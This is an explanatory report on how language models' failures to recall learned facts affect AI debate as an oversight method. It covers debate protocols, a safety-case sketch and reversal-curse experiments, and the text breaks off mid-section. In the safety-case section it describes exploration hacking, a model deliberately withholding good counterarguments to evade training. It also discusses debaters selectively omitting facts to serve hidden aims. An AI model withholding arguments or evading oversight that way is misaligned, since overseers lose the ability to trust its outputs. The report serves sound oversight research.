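# Recall gaps in language models and the honest debater in AI debate

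## Debate, honest debaters and human stand-ins

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The method needs a debater who can produce the facts that expose a false claim, but language models cannot always recall facts they have learned.

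*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there. This is an illustration, not a measured result for a named model. Suppose a debate depends on the second question. One debater wrongly answers "the Smiths". The other is honest and has learned the fact, but the question doesn't mention Oasis and the debater cannot recall the name. The judge, who knows little about British rock, reads one confident answer and no rebuttal.

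### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the original version of the game while working at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
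5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, the game can stop at step 2, where the system gives its answer without debating it. The hope is that it has learned to give true answers because they win debates. Each debater picks the answer it expects to defend best, and neither has to take the false side, so the scheme works only if the truth is easier to defend. Irving and colleagues hypothesize that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

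The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, she loses. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, without listing every other consideration, such as the beaches or the month of the year. If both debaters are strong and chose that line because it was their best, its outcome is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, a novice can learn something about an opening move in Go by watching two strong players finish the game and counting the score.

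Debate is supposed to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a judge who can follow arguments they could not have come up with, and who can check facts but does not know where to look. An honest debater shows the judge where to look, which requires the debater to remember what the judge does not. In the holiday example, the judge did not need to remember the passport, but a debater did.

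Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write that much of the promise of debate rests on incentives for honest arguments that lead to correct verdicts. An incentive can only draw out an argument that the debater is able to make, though. In the classic protocols a debater who cannot identify the flaw in an opponent's argument loses, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out. They have in mind arguments whose flaws would take either debater far too much computation to find. The Boardwalk case is humbler. Anyone who can think of Oasis can find the flaw at once. (Debate also has formal guarantees, and these come with their own assumptions about what debaters can do.)

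### Why people sit in the debaters' seats

Debate in natural language was well beyond the AI systems of 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that two people play the AI debaters and a third person judge. Researchers in human-computer interaction call this kind of substitution a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, although here the participants would know that people were standing in for the machines.

Such an experiment was attractive because it involves no machine learning, so it tests only whether people are good enough judges. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would remove biases and add reasoning power if the judge's ability was above some threshold, but would amplify the judge's weaknesses if it was below. Only experiments with people can show which side of the threshold people are on, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) again calls for them.

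Future AI debaters are meant to be cleverer than the judge, and experimenters cannot recruit superhuman people to stand in for them. Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better. The experimenter gives the debaters information that the judge lacks and limits how much of it they can pass on.

Irving and Askell describe two versions of debate. In the first, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. In the second version, two experts argue about a question from their own field in front of a lay judge, and one of them lies. The field could be physics, law or cricket. The experts might be allowed to use a sentence or a paragraph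 from Wikipedia as evidence that the judge can trust.

These versions differ greatly in how much the debater has to remember. A debater looking at a photograph has to remember almost nothing, while an expert has to recall the relevant fact unaided, in whatever form the argument requires. An honest expert who can do this has a skill that a model may lack.

Irving and Askell acknowledged that debates between people would not perfectly match debates between AI systems. Their worries about the debaters mostly concerned the liar. People give themselves away when they lie, through tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time they need to invent something. Experts may have spent their careers trying to tell the truth and be bad at lying. A win for the honest side could then mean only that the liar was incompetent. Irving and Askell also noted that answers will get worse if debaters cannot think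 of important arguments and counterarguments. They did not pursue this and turned to the judge, which was reasonable for a paper about judges.

Experiments with human debaters may make debate look better than it would be with models, for two reasons. Irving and Askell worry that a human liar may be weaker than a machine liar. A recall gap (a difference between what a model has learned and what it can state when asked) would add a second bias, because an honest human may be stronger than an honest machine. This second bias is an inference, and it depends on whether experts are better than models at recalling what they know.

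The original reason for using people is now much weaker, because language models can hold a debate in ordinary English. Models have also stood in for people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges. But there is still a case for human debaters. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends testing oversight protocols empirically, with human participants where language models are not yet capable enough to carry out a protocol.

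The agenda suggests, for instance, a human trial of prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol in which one side breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. It also includes the question of whether human experiments can reproduce the benefits of cross-examination, a rule that lets one side question a separate copy of the other debater and compare the answers. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that cross-examination relies on snapshots of a debater's mental state, and nobody can take a full snapshot of a person. Recall may be another area where people are poor substitutes for models.

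### Knowing a fact and being able to say it

Five terms are needed to state the problem properly.

- *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can draw from its trained weights, without documents or search. A model with no internet access that can still name the capital of Peru has this kind of knowledge.
- *In-context information* is text that the model has in front of it when it answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters can read the science-fiction story they are arguing about, and the non-expert judge cannot.
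- *Encoding*: a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one setting close to the one in which it learned it. It reads an article about Oasis that breaks off just before the name of the first venue, and it continues with "the Boardwalk".
- *Recall* is producing a fact in answer to a question that does not contain it. The question is which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, and the model answers "Oasis".
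- *Recognition* is picking out or confirming a fact once somebody has stated it. The model sees Oasis in a list of four bands and chooses it.

The notion of encoding comes from Calderon and colleagues, who define it by behaviour because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models. They deliberately set a low bar, counting a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on either of two tasks that surround the fact with its original context. The bar for *knowing* a fact is deliberately high, since the model has to reach the same mark on every one of four questions, which vary the wording and the direction. A model that encodes a fact but falls short on one of the four questions doesn't count as knowing it, so some gap between the two measures is likely by construction, which matters when interpreting a large one.

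The ideas of recognition and recall come from the study of human memory. *Graceful forgetting* (2025), a paper on memory as a process, uses the example of seeing a face: in recognition you know you have seen it before, and in recall you also remember the name. In the paper's statistical view of memory, a mind stores something like a probability distribution. Recognition evaluates that distribution at a supplied value, while recall draws a value from it.

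A debate calls for both recall and recognition. The judge can rely largely on recognition, since Irving and Askell require that there be some facts the judge can either look up or recognise as true once a debater presents them. The honest debater can also use recognition on anything the opponent says. But the opponent usually leaves out the fact that would refute a false claim, so the honest debater has to recall it. In the Boardwalk debate, mentioning Oasis would expose the opponent's claim as false, so a competent liar will leave it out.

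The honest debater may still be able to refute the claim without thinking of Oasis. It could ask itself where the Smiths played their first gig, and if it remembers a different venue, it can use that to refute the claim. So a debater that fails to recall one fact does not automatically lose the debate. How much these failures matter depends on how often there is another way to refute a claim and how often the debater finds it.

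### Three ways to get it wrong

If a model in the debate answers "the Smiths" itself, a judge who reads only the transcript cannot distinguish between three possible explanations. The model may be lying, because it has "Oasis" available but expects the false answer to win. It may never have learned where Oasis first played. Or it may have learned the fact but be unable to produce it from this question. Calderon and colleagues call the missing fact an empty shelf and the inaccessible one a lost key.

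Writers on debate do not always distinguish between lying, never having learned a fact, and failing to recall it. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers", so all three count as dishonesty. This is defensible for their purpose, because they are sketching a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting), which needs a limit on the share of wrong answers, whatever the cause. The definition is less useful for working out what debate training can repair. A well-chosen reward can remove the incentive to lie, but it cannot by itself supply a fact that the model never learned. When a debater does not know the answer, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward it for admitting ignorance and successfully arguing that the ignorance is justified.

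Neither remedy suits failed recall very well. There is no lie to punish, and if the debater has no sign that a relevant fact exists, it has no particular reason to admit ignorance. Self-play could make this worse, because two copies of one model are likely to share gaps. Both might settle on the Smiths, and the debate would end in a false verdict without either side lying. This report therefore uses *honest debater* to mean only a debater that argues for what it takes to be true. Such a debater can be wrong or leave out something it has learned.

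It is an open question whether a model in a human expert's place could state what it knows as well as the expert can. There are reasons to think it might. Experts also forget facts or have them on the tip of the tongue, so a model would not need perfect recall to match them. A model can also work through intermediate text before it answers, and a debate gives it several turns in which it could recall a missing name.

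One reason for doubt is that a model trained on "A is B" may fail when a question gives B and asks for A, which researchers call the reversal curse. An expert who has taught and argued about a subject for years has probably approached the same facts from many directions, but this is a conjecture that needs its own evidence.

No debate experiment appears to have measured recall failures directly. Any conclusion about them has to combine research on memory in models with research on memory in experts, and take into account whether the debaters in past experiments had to remember anything or had the text in front of them.

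## What debate theory assumes an honest debater can do

Researchers have proved several results about when debate rewards true answers. Each proof assumes the honest debater has certain abilities, but none distinguishes knowing a fact from being able to state it. It is therefore not obvious what the proofs require of a debater's recall.

### Optimal play

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists roughly equate this with being feasible to compute. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

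How much such a judge can decide depends on how many statements the debaters make:

- With no debate, the judge answers the question q directly, as H(q). Questions that yield to this treatment form the class P.
- With one statement x, the judge checks evidence that somebody else has found. The answer is yes if there is some x for which H(q, x) is true. This gives the class NP.
- With two statements, Alice picks x and Bob replies with y. Alice wins if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y that Bob could choose.
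- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The last step has a short proof. By a textbook theorem, any PSPACE question can be written as a formula of the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂...", ending in a polynomial-time check. Two debaters take turns choosing the values, the first trying to make the formula true and the second trying to make it false. If both play optimally, the first wins exactly when the answer is yes.

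Assuming that Alice plays optimally is a large assumption. "There is an x" is true if a winning statement exists anywhere among all possible statements, and optimal play means that Alice finds one whenever it exists. The theorem does not specify how she finds it.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Alice states how many primes lie below some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test.

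Bob needs the true counts to do this. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps to compute them for numbers with n binary digits. If he guesses instead, and Alice keeps her error in one half each time, he has an even chance of choosing that half at each split. For numbers up to about a million there are twenty splits, so he would catch her about once in a million debates.

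A debater with unlimited computing power can also replace recall with recognition. If it cannot think of Oasis, it can try every string of letters up to some length, run the judge's algorithm on each possible debate and keep a string that wins. A real model can attempt only a small version of this search. It might list twenty British bands and check where each one first played, which works if Oasis is on the list and the model thinks of making one.

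Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They hope that real debaters close to optimal play will be honest, "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human", though they say this hope is far from a solid argument. An honest debater with a recall gap fits their description quite well. However, an opponent may be able to steer the debate towards arguments that the honest debater will miss.

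### Debaters that do not know

In the 2018 proposal, a debater gets a reward for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could plead ignorance on every question, and debate would be useless.

In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. In another example, the debaters argue about who would win a board game, in a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice can plead ignorance by claiming that the game will last too long to settle, then try to prove it by playing for delay while Bob plays for a quick win. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves.

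Both examples concern ignorance that the debaters can test by arguing. Failed recall is harder to justify this way. A debater can say that it does not know which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, but it has no obvious way to show that its ignorance is reasonable. The opponent can rebut this claim by naming the right band. A dishonest opponent can also name the wrong one, and a judge who knows nothing about the subject may prefer a confident answer to none. The reward would then push debaters towards guessing.

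It is also hard to measure how often a debater should plead ignorance. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance so often that debate stopped being useful, but they might not notice if she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing that out. A recall gap that both debaters share would produce this second error, and the record of wins and losses would look normal.

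### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater has to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge has to do much less work than either debater.

The task is treated as a computation of T steps, which could be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps need outside information, which comes from an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also represent search results or sensor readings. The debaters and the judge all have access to the same oracle.

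The black box rules out some famous theorems about how a weak checker can verify the claims of one powerful prover, because those theorems fail when the computation consults an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get round this by making two provers compete. The simplest version of their protocol uses cross-examination and has three steps:

1. Debater A writes out the transcript of the entire computation.
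2. Debater B names a step that A supposedly got wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the one step, consulting a human if the step calls for judgement.

If the answer is yes, an honest A must produce an entirely correct transcript. If the answer is no, an honest B must run the computation itself and find an error in A's transcript. Each has to run the computation about once, which takes time proportional to T log T. The human answers a constant number of questions, however long the transcript is.

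In training, the debaters predict how a human would answer their queries instead of asking one, using knowledge from pre-training or earlier debates. The proof assumes that these predictions are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this "may attribute too much power to these systems" and leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. A model with a recall gap fits the proof's assumption poorly, since it may have learned an answer that it cannot give when the query takes an unfamiliar form.

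A second version of the protocol allows for human judgements that vary from one person to the next. In this version the debaters state probabilities, and the proof requires an honest debater to estimate the chance of each outcome to within 1/(8d). Here d is about 150 times K, a number that measures how strongly the final answer depends on the oracle. With K = 1, the permitted error is 1 in 1,200. These constants exist to make the proof work and don't indicate how much accuracy debate would need in practice, but they show how far the proof's honest debater is from a model that sometimes fails to recall something it knows.

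The paper's worked example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. A searches the literature, discards studies with clear flaws and analyses the rest. If A wrongly discards a study, B can see it in the transcript and object, so recognition may be enough. If A never lists the study, B has nothing in the transcript to recognise and must either remember that the study exists or search for it. The oracle can include a search engine, which would remove much of the difficulty. If B has to rely on parametric knowledge, recall becomes essential.

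Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate after training, while the system is in use, without human feedback, and to trust A's output unless B points out a flaw. If B fails to recall the relevant study, A's output will get through just as it would if B had checked everything and found no error.

Cross-examination makes a further demand. With language models, questioning a separate copy can be as simple as asking the same model again with the earlier debate removed from its context. The idea is that liars will struggle to keep their stories consistent. An honest debater has to be consistent as well, though, and it could fail if it recalls a fact in one context but not in another. The judge might then take a lapse of recall for a lie. (Rewording alone can make models contradict themselves.)

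A judge also cannot infer much from the absence of a fact. Holland and colleagues show, for the version with probabilities, that debaters can keep a good chance of winning while choosing among slightly different reports to serve a hidden aim. More broadly, they note that debaters may choose which correct claims to present. If a fact is missing, the debater may have left it out on purpose or failed to recall it, and the transcript would look the same either way.

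### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single branch of an argument, because writing out a full transcript takes a lot of work. It has to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Such arguments have also appeared in trials with people.

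Their example is a large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims none contains a factor. Both debaters can tell with a quick test that the number is not prime. But to say *which* interval contains a factor, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no known method does that efficiently.

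A forgotten fact is a different kind of obstacle, since the right prompt might bring it back at once. The effect on a classic debate can be the same: the honest debater suspects that something is wrong and cannot say where. Prover-estimator debate changes what the honest side has to do in that position. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
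2. Alice breaks the claim into q smaller claims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks one of these claims to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds, until the claims are simple enough for human judgement to settle.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. Alice gains if she has correctly predicted the direction of his error. She gains more if the error is large, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

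Bob doesn't need to find the flaw if he can estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pursue a true one, so his error is only ten percentage points and she gains little. In the Boardwalk debate, Bob could put a sensible probability on "the Smiths" without thinking of Oasis, perhaps because he has learned that confident answers to questions of this kind are often wrong. This application to recall is an inference, but it suggests that a recall gap harms an honest estimator less than an honest debater in the classic game.

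Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists. For every possible Alice, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and whose probabilities Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. They construct him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can spot a difference. Each correction requires the true answers, so the procedure, as they note, "cannot be run". The proof leaves open whether ordinary training would find such a Bob.

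The guarantee that the honest prover can win requires a condition called *provability*. With high probability over the questions, a single strategy must correctly answer the original question and every smaller question in the breakdown, down to the individual pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this as the case where an AI can solve any subproblem "if asked, and thus in some sense 'knows' the correct answer". A model with a recall gap can know the answer, in the sense of encoding it, and still be unable to give it when asked.

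Recall is especially difficult in the last round, where the prover must give the relevant pieces of evidence "with no other debate context". This presumably stops her from tailoring her evidence to the debate, but it also removes text that might have helped her remember. She may therefore be unable to state a fact that she could have stated in the middle of an argument.

A second condition, *stability*, requires that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ times ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Even if a sixth of all the studies were worthless, a majority would still favour the drug, and they calculate ρ = 4 for this case. A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the original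 main theorem. Stability limits the damage from many small uncertainties, but it does not supply the answer to a decisive subclaim when the prover cannot recall it.

If the prover falls short of either condition, the protocol mainly becomes less useful. The guarantee that an honest prover can win (*completeness*) depends on both conditions, but the guarantee that a good estimator can hold down the rewards of a wrong prover (*soundness*) depends on neither. A prover with poor recall would thus tend to lose cases that she should have won, and developers could see this in her average payoff, which should stay below a known threshold. This is an advantage over classic debate, where a recall gap on the critic's side can let a false answer win, but it holds only if training has produced a good estimator.

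### The safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketched their safety case for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company with prover-estimator debate in mind. They argue that training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, that debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a small share of cases, that this share stays small while the system is in use, and that a small number of mistakes cannot cause a disaster in this setting.

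Since nobody can check the system's answers directly, the second claim relies on a comparison with an imaginary procedure called M, which would work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about each line. Running M would take far too much computation, and debate is meant to reach the same verdicts by following one line. The comparison holds only if the debaters are good enough to pick the lines that matter. M would include the argument from Oasis, but a real debate includes it only if one of the debaters produces it, so a recall gap is one way for debate and M to reach different verdicts.

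Buhl and colleagues discuss a related problem, which is that some knowledge is hard to turn into arguments. A model may learn rules of thumb from a great many examples, and translating them into explicit arguments might take an enormous number of steps. Some truths may be knowable only through such rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest that research taste, the sense of which projects are promising, could be hard to defend by deduction. This concern doesn't apply to the Boardwalk fact, which is easy to put into an argument once recalled.

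A closer parallel is what Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, it might hold back good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. The safety case needs evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence.

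If a debater forgets a counterargument, the debate has the same gap as if the debater had withheld it deliberately. Some of the suggested checks might find this gap. One is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best, which could turn up a fact that the model recalls only once in fifty tries. Another is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward drops. That check could miss a recall gap, because if the extra training doesn't help Bob recall the fact, Alice's reward won't change and the pair will pass.

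The safety case allows a small rate of error, so it can tolerate some recall failures. How many depends on whether the failures are scattered. Buhl and colleagues would put each finished research paper through several debates and use it only if every debate finds it true. Repeating the debate catches occasional lapses, but it helps much less when the same model fails to recall a fact every time.

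### A small model of a missing fact

A simple formula helps to show when recall matters. It is this report's own illustration and comes from none of the works above. Suppose that one fact would decide a debate and that the honest debater has encoded it. The fact enters the debate, in a form that the honest side can use, with probability

r + (1 − r) · c · v

Here r is the probability that the honest debater recalls the fact unaided. c is the probability that someone else states the fact if the honest debater does not recall it, and v is the probability that the honest debater then recognises it as true and relevant.

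Take r = 0.7, v = 0.95 and c = 0.5. The honest debater recalls the fact in 70% of debates. In half of the remaining 30%, somebody else brings it up, and the debater nearly always recognises it. The total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.84. If nobody else ever states the fact, then c = 0 and the total falls to 0.70. Recognition is still excellent in this second case, but it contributes nothing. (All of these values are invented. Tests on models, described later, give measured rates of recall and recognition.)

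A dishonest opponent has an incentive to keep c low, because stating the decisive fact would make the honest side win. It can also avoid topics that might bring up the fact. The judge, who knows less than either debater, is unlikely to supply it.

Irving and colleagues mention one design that might raise c, in which each debater can access the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, if not to refute. If the opponent's activations represent "Oasis" while it avoids saying so, the honest debater might be able to detect the name there.

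This would not help if the opponent cannot recall the fact either. Irving and colleagues recommend running both debaters on the same weights, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies that the other cannot refute. But debaters with the same weights also have the same parametric knowledge, and they probably learned each fact from the same texts in the same direction. Suppose each recalls a fact 70% of the time and both would state it if they could. If their failures are independent, at least one of them recalls it in 91% of debates. If they always fail together, the figure is 70%, the same as for one debater alone.

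Two copies of a model debating each other probably share some recall gaps but not all. They argue for different answers and read different text just before they speak, and models usually pick their words with some randomness. Any of these differences could let one copy recall a fact that the other misses. The overlap in gaps is inferred from how the copies are built, and its size would have to be measured by experiment.

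### When a false claim works as a reminder

The formula is too pessimistic because it counts only one way for the honest debater to win. A liar who avoids the decisive fact still has to make a false claim. That claim may remind the honest debater of what it knows, and refuting the claim may require only recognition rather than recall.

This can help a lot. If r is still 0.7 and c is still 0, but the opponent's claim leads the honest debater to an adequate refutation in 40% of the cases where recall fails, the honest side has an answer in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 82% of debates. That is close to the 85% it would have if the opponent stated the fact half the time.

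A false claim works best as a reminder when it includes details that help the debater refute it. For example, the claim about the Smiths names a band whose first venue the debater may remember. When a transcript misquotes a rule or miscopies a number, the error is visible in the text. Protocols that make the opponent spell out its reasoning therefore help the honest debater, because each extra step is another chance to notice an error.

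Debate works less well when the honest debater must explain an error as well as notice it. The debater may sense that "the Smiths" is wrong without being able to give a reason. An estimator can express this doubt as a low probability, but in the classic game the judge sees two debaters who disagree and a claim that nobody has refuted.

The reminder is weakest against claims that something does not exist, such as "No study contradicts this result", "the plan has no serious drawback" and "no well-known band started at this venue". A single counterexample would make any of these false, but the wording doesn't identify it, so the honest debater has to produce the study, drawback or band itself. In the PSPACE argument, this corresponds to finding an x after being told only that none exists. The debater can use recognition to test candidates, but it has to recall them first unless it can look them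 up.

Omissions pose the same problem: in the holiday debate, nothing in the answer "Bali" mentions passports.

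## Training experiments on facts learned in one direction

An honest debater who has to supply a missing fact must recall it using the question as a cue. The clearest evidence that language models can fail at this comes from experiments with invented facts, because the researchers know exactly what a model has read about each fact and in what order.

### The reversal experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to make up names and matching descriptions. One of their inventions is Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts into three groups of 30:

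- In the first group, the name always came before the description.
- In the second, the description always came before the name.
- In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. These facts were not part of the test. They were there to help the model learn that such statements can be turned round.

Each fact came in 30 paraphrases for each order in which it was stated, which made 3,600 short documents. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, meaning that they trained the existing model a little further. They then asked the model about each fact in ten phrasings it had not seen.

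When questions followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions in the description-first group and the exact description for 50.0% of names in the name-first group. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When questions reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

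A model could score zero and still have partly learned a fact, if the correct name became more likely without becoming the model's first choice. Berglund and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. With 30 facts per model, the test could miss a small effect, but in eleven of the twelve models the random name was on average slightly more likely than the correct one.

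Varying the training settings, using a second family of models (Llama-1) and rewriting the facts as questions and answers did not fix the problem. Increasing the data to 100 facts per group, with 100 paraphrases each, did not fix it either. With the larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 named the person from the description 99.9% of the time in the trained direction, but answered 0.0% of the reversed questions correctly.

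GPT-3 can reverse a statement when the statement is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact into the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the opposite order. Three of the four model sizes got every question right, and the smallest scored 100% in one direction and 96.7% in the other. So the models could answer reversed questions, and failed only when the fact had to come from their weights.

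This contrast matters for debate because a debater that only read an article about Oasis during training may be unable to say which band first played at the Boardwalk, while a debater with the article in its context should have no trouble. Once anyone states the fact during the debate, it is in the context, and both sides can use it in either direction.

Because the experimenters wrote the training text, they can identify what caused the failure. Models fail to produce the name for facts in the name-first group and the description for facts in the description-first group, so the order of the text, not the difficulty of the facts, must be the cause. The experiment cannot measure how often a commercial model fails on real questions. Many facts appear on the web in both orders, often hundreds of times, and Berglund and colleagues expect this to mask the effect for well-known facts.

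Their second experiment used real facts. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

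The two percentages have different denominators. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already supplied the parent, so on those pairs the comparison is really 100% against 33%. That sounds worse, but Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions here tentative, with good reason. They did not know what GPT-4 had read. It may also have learned during fine-tuning to avoid giving out information about private individuals, and small changes to the prompt might have raised its score. To address the privacy explanation they tested Llama-1 models that had received no such fine-tuning, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. (Reverse questions for newer models come up later.)

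The third experiment used instructions instead of biographical facts. Berglund and colleagues trained some Llama-1 models on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" and others on "answer with this answer when you see this question", which puts the answer first. For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the training data also included an example of the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, models whose instructions put the question first scored above 80%, while the others scored below 7%, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance. The effect therefore isn't limited to facts about names and parents.

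In all three experiments, a model might have inferred the reversed fact without stating it, because it is trained to predict text, not to report what it believes. Berglund and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out. The possibility makes little difference for a debater, because a judge can't use an inference that isn't in the transcript.

### Why one direction does not teach the other

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's whole memory is a table of scores. Each row stands for a name the model has just read, and each column for a name that could come next. The four names are Oasis, the Smiths, the Boardwalk and the Haçienda. To get probabilities from a row, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. At the start every score is zero, so every name has a probability of 25%.

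Now the model reads "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk". Ordinary training rewards it for predicting the next name, and the standard update to the scores in the Oasis row is:

- the score of the Boardwalk rises by η × (1 − p)
- the score of each other name falls by η × p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the name in question, and η is the step size. With η = 1, the Boardwalk's score rises to 0.75 and the other three fall to −0.25. The probability of "the Boardwalk" after "Oasis" is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 48%. After ten such updates it is about 92%.

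The question about the Boardwalk uses a different row. The model never had to predict what comes after "the Boardwalk" in the training text, so the scores in that row haven't changed. The probability of "Oasis" there is still 25%, the same as for the Smiths.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the table as a special case to explain the more general results in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. In a real model the rows are not fully separate, because the model represents each name as a vector (a long list of numbers) and these vectors overlap. Zhu and colleagues analyse a model that scores y after x as xᵀΘy, where x and y are the vectors and Θ is a grid of weights. If the vectors have length 1, an update on "A, then B" raises the score of B after A by roughly η and changes the score of A after B by roughly η times the square of the overlap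 between the two vectors. With an overlap of 0.05, the reverse score gains only 0.0025 for every 1 that the forward score gains.

Zhu and colleagues prove that training this model can make the error on the forward facts as small as you like while the error on a reversed fact stays large. This happens even though the model sees every other pair in both directions, which is plenty of evidence that the relation is reversible. They prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a much simplified version of the network behind modern language models. The probability of the right answer approaches one in the trained direction, but in the untrained direction it never exceeds one divided by the vocabulary size, which is the chance of guessing it at random.

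These proofs need strong assumptions, such as weights that start at zero and names that are a single token (the unit of text that a model reads). So Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in one direction. It learned its training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing when tested on the 60 pairs in the untrained direction. Its scores leading from one name to another were also close to zero in that direction.

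The difficulty with training models to treat both directions alike is that most sentences should not be reversed. Zhu and colleagues point out that a symmetric training rule might teach a model that reads "John is tall" to produce "tall is John". A model has to learn which relations are reversible, and the usual training rule does little to help it apply that knowledge to new facts.

The same analysis covers another failure. A model that learns that A leads to B, and separately that B leads to C, does not automatically learn that A leads to C. The model can easily get around this by writing down B and continuing from there. Reversal is harder because the model has no first step to take from the Boardwalk towards Oasis.

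### Which training text makes a fact usable

Direction explains only some recall failures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) show in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can memorise a text word for word and still be unable to answer forward questions about it.

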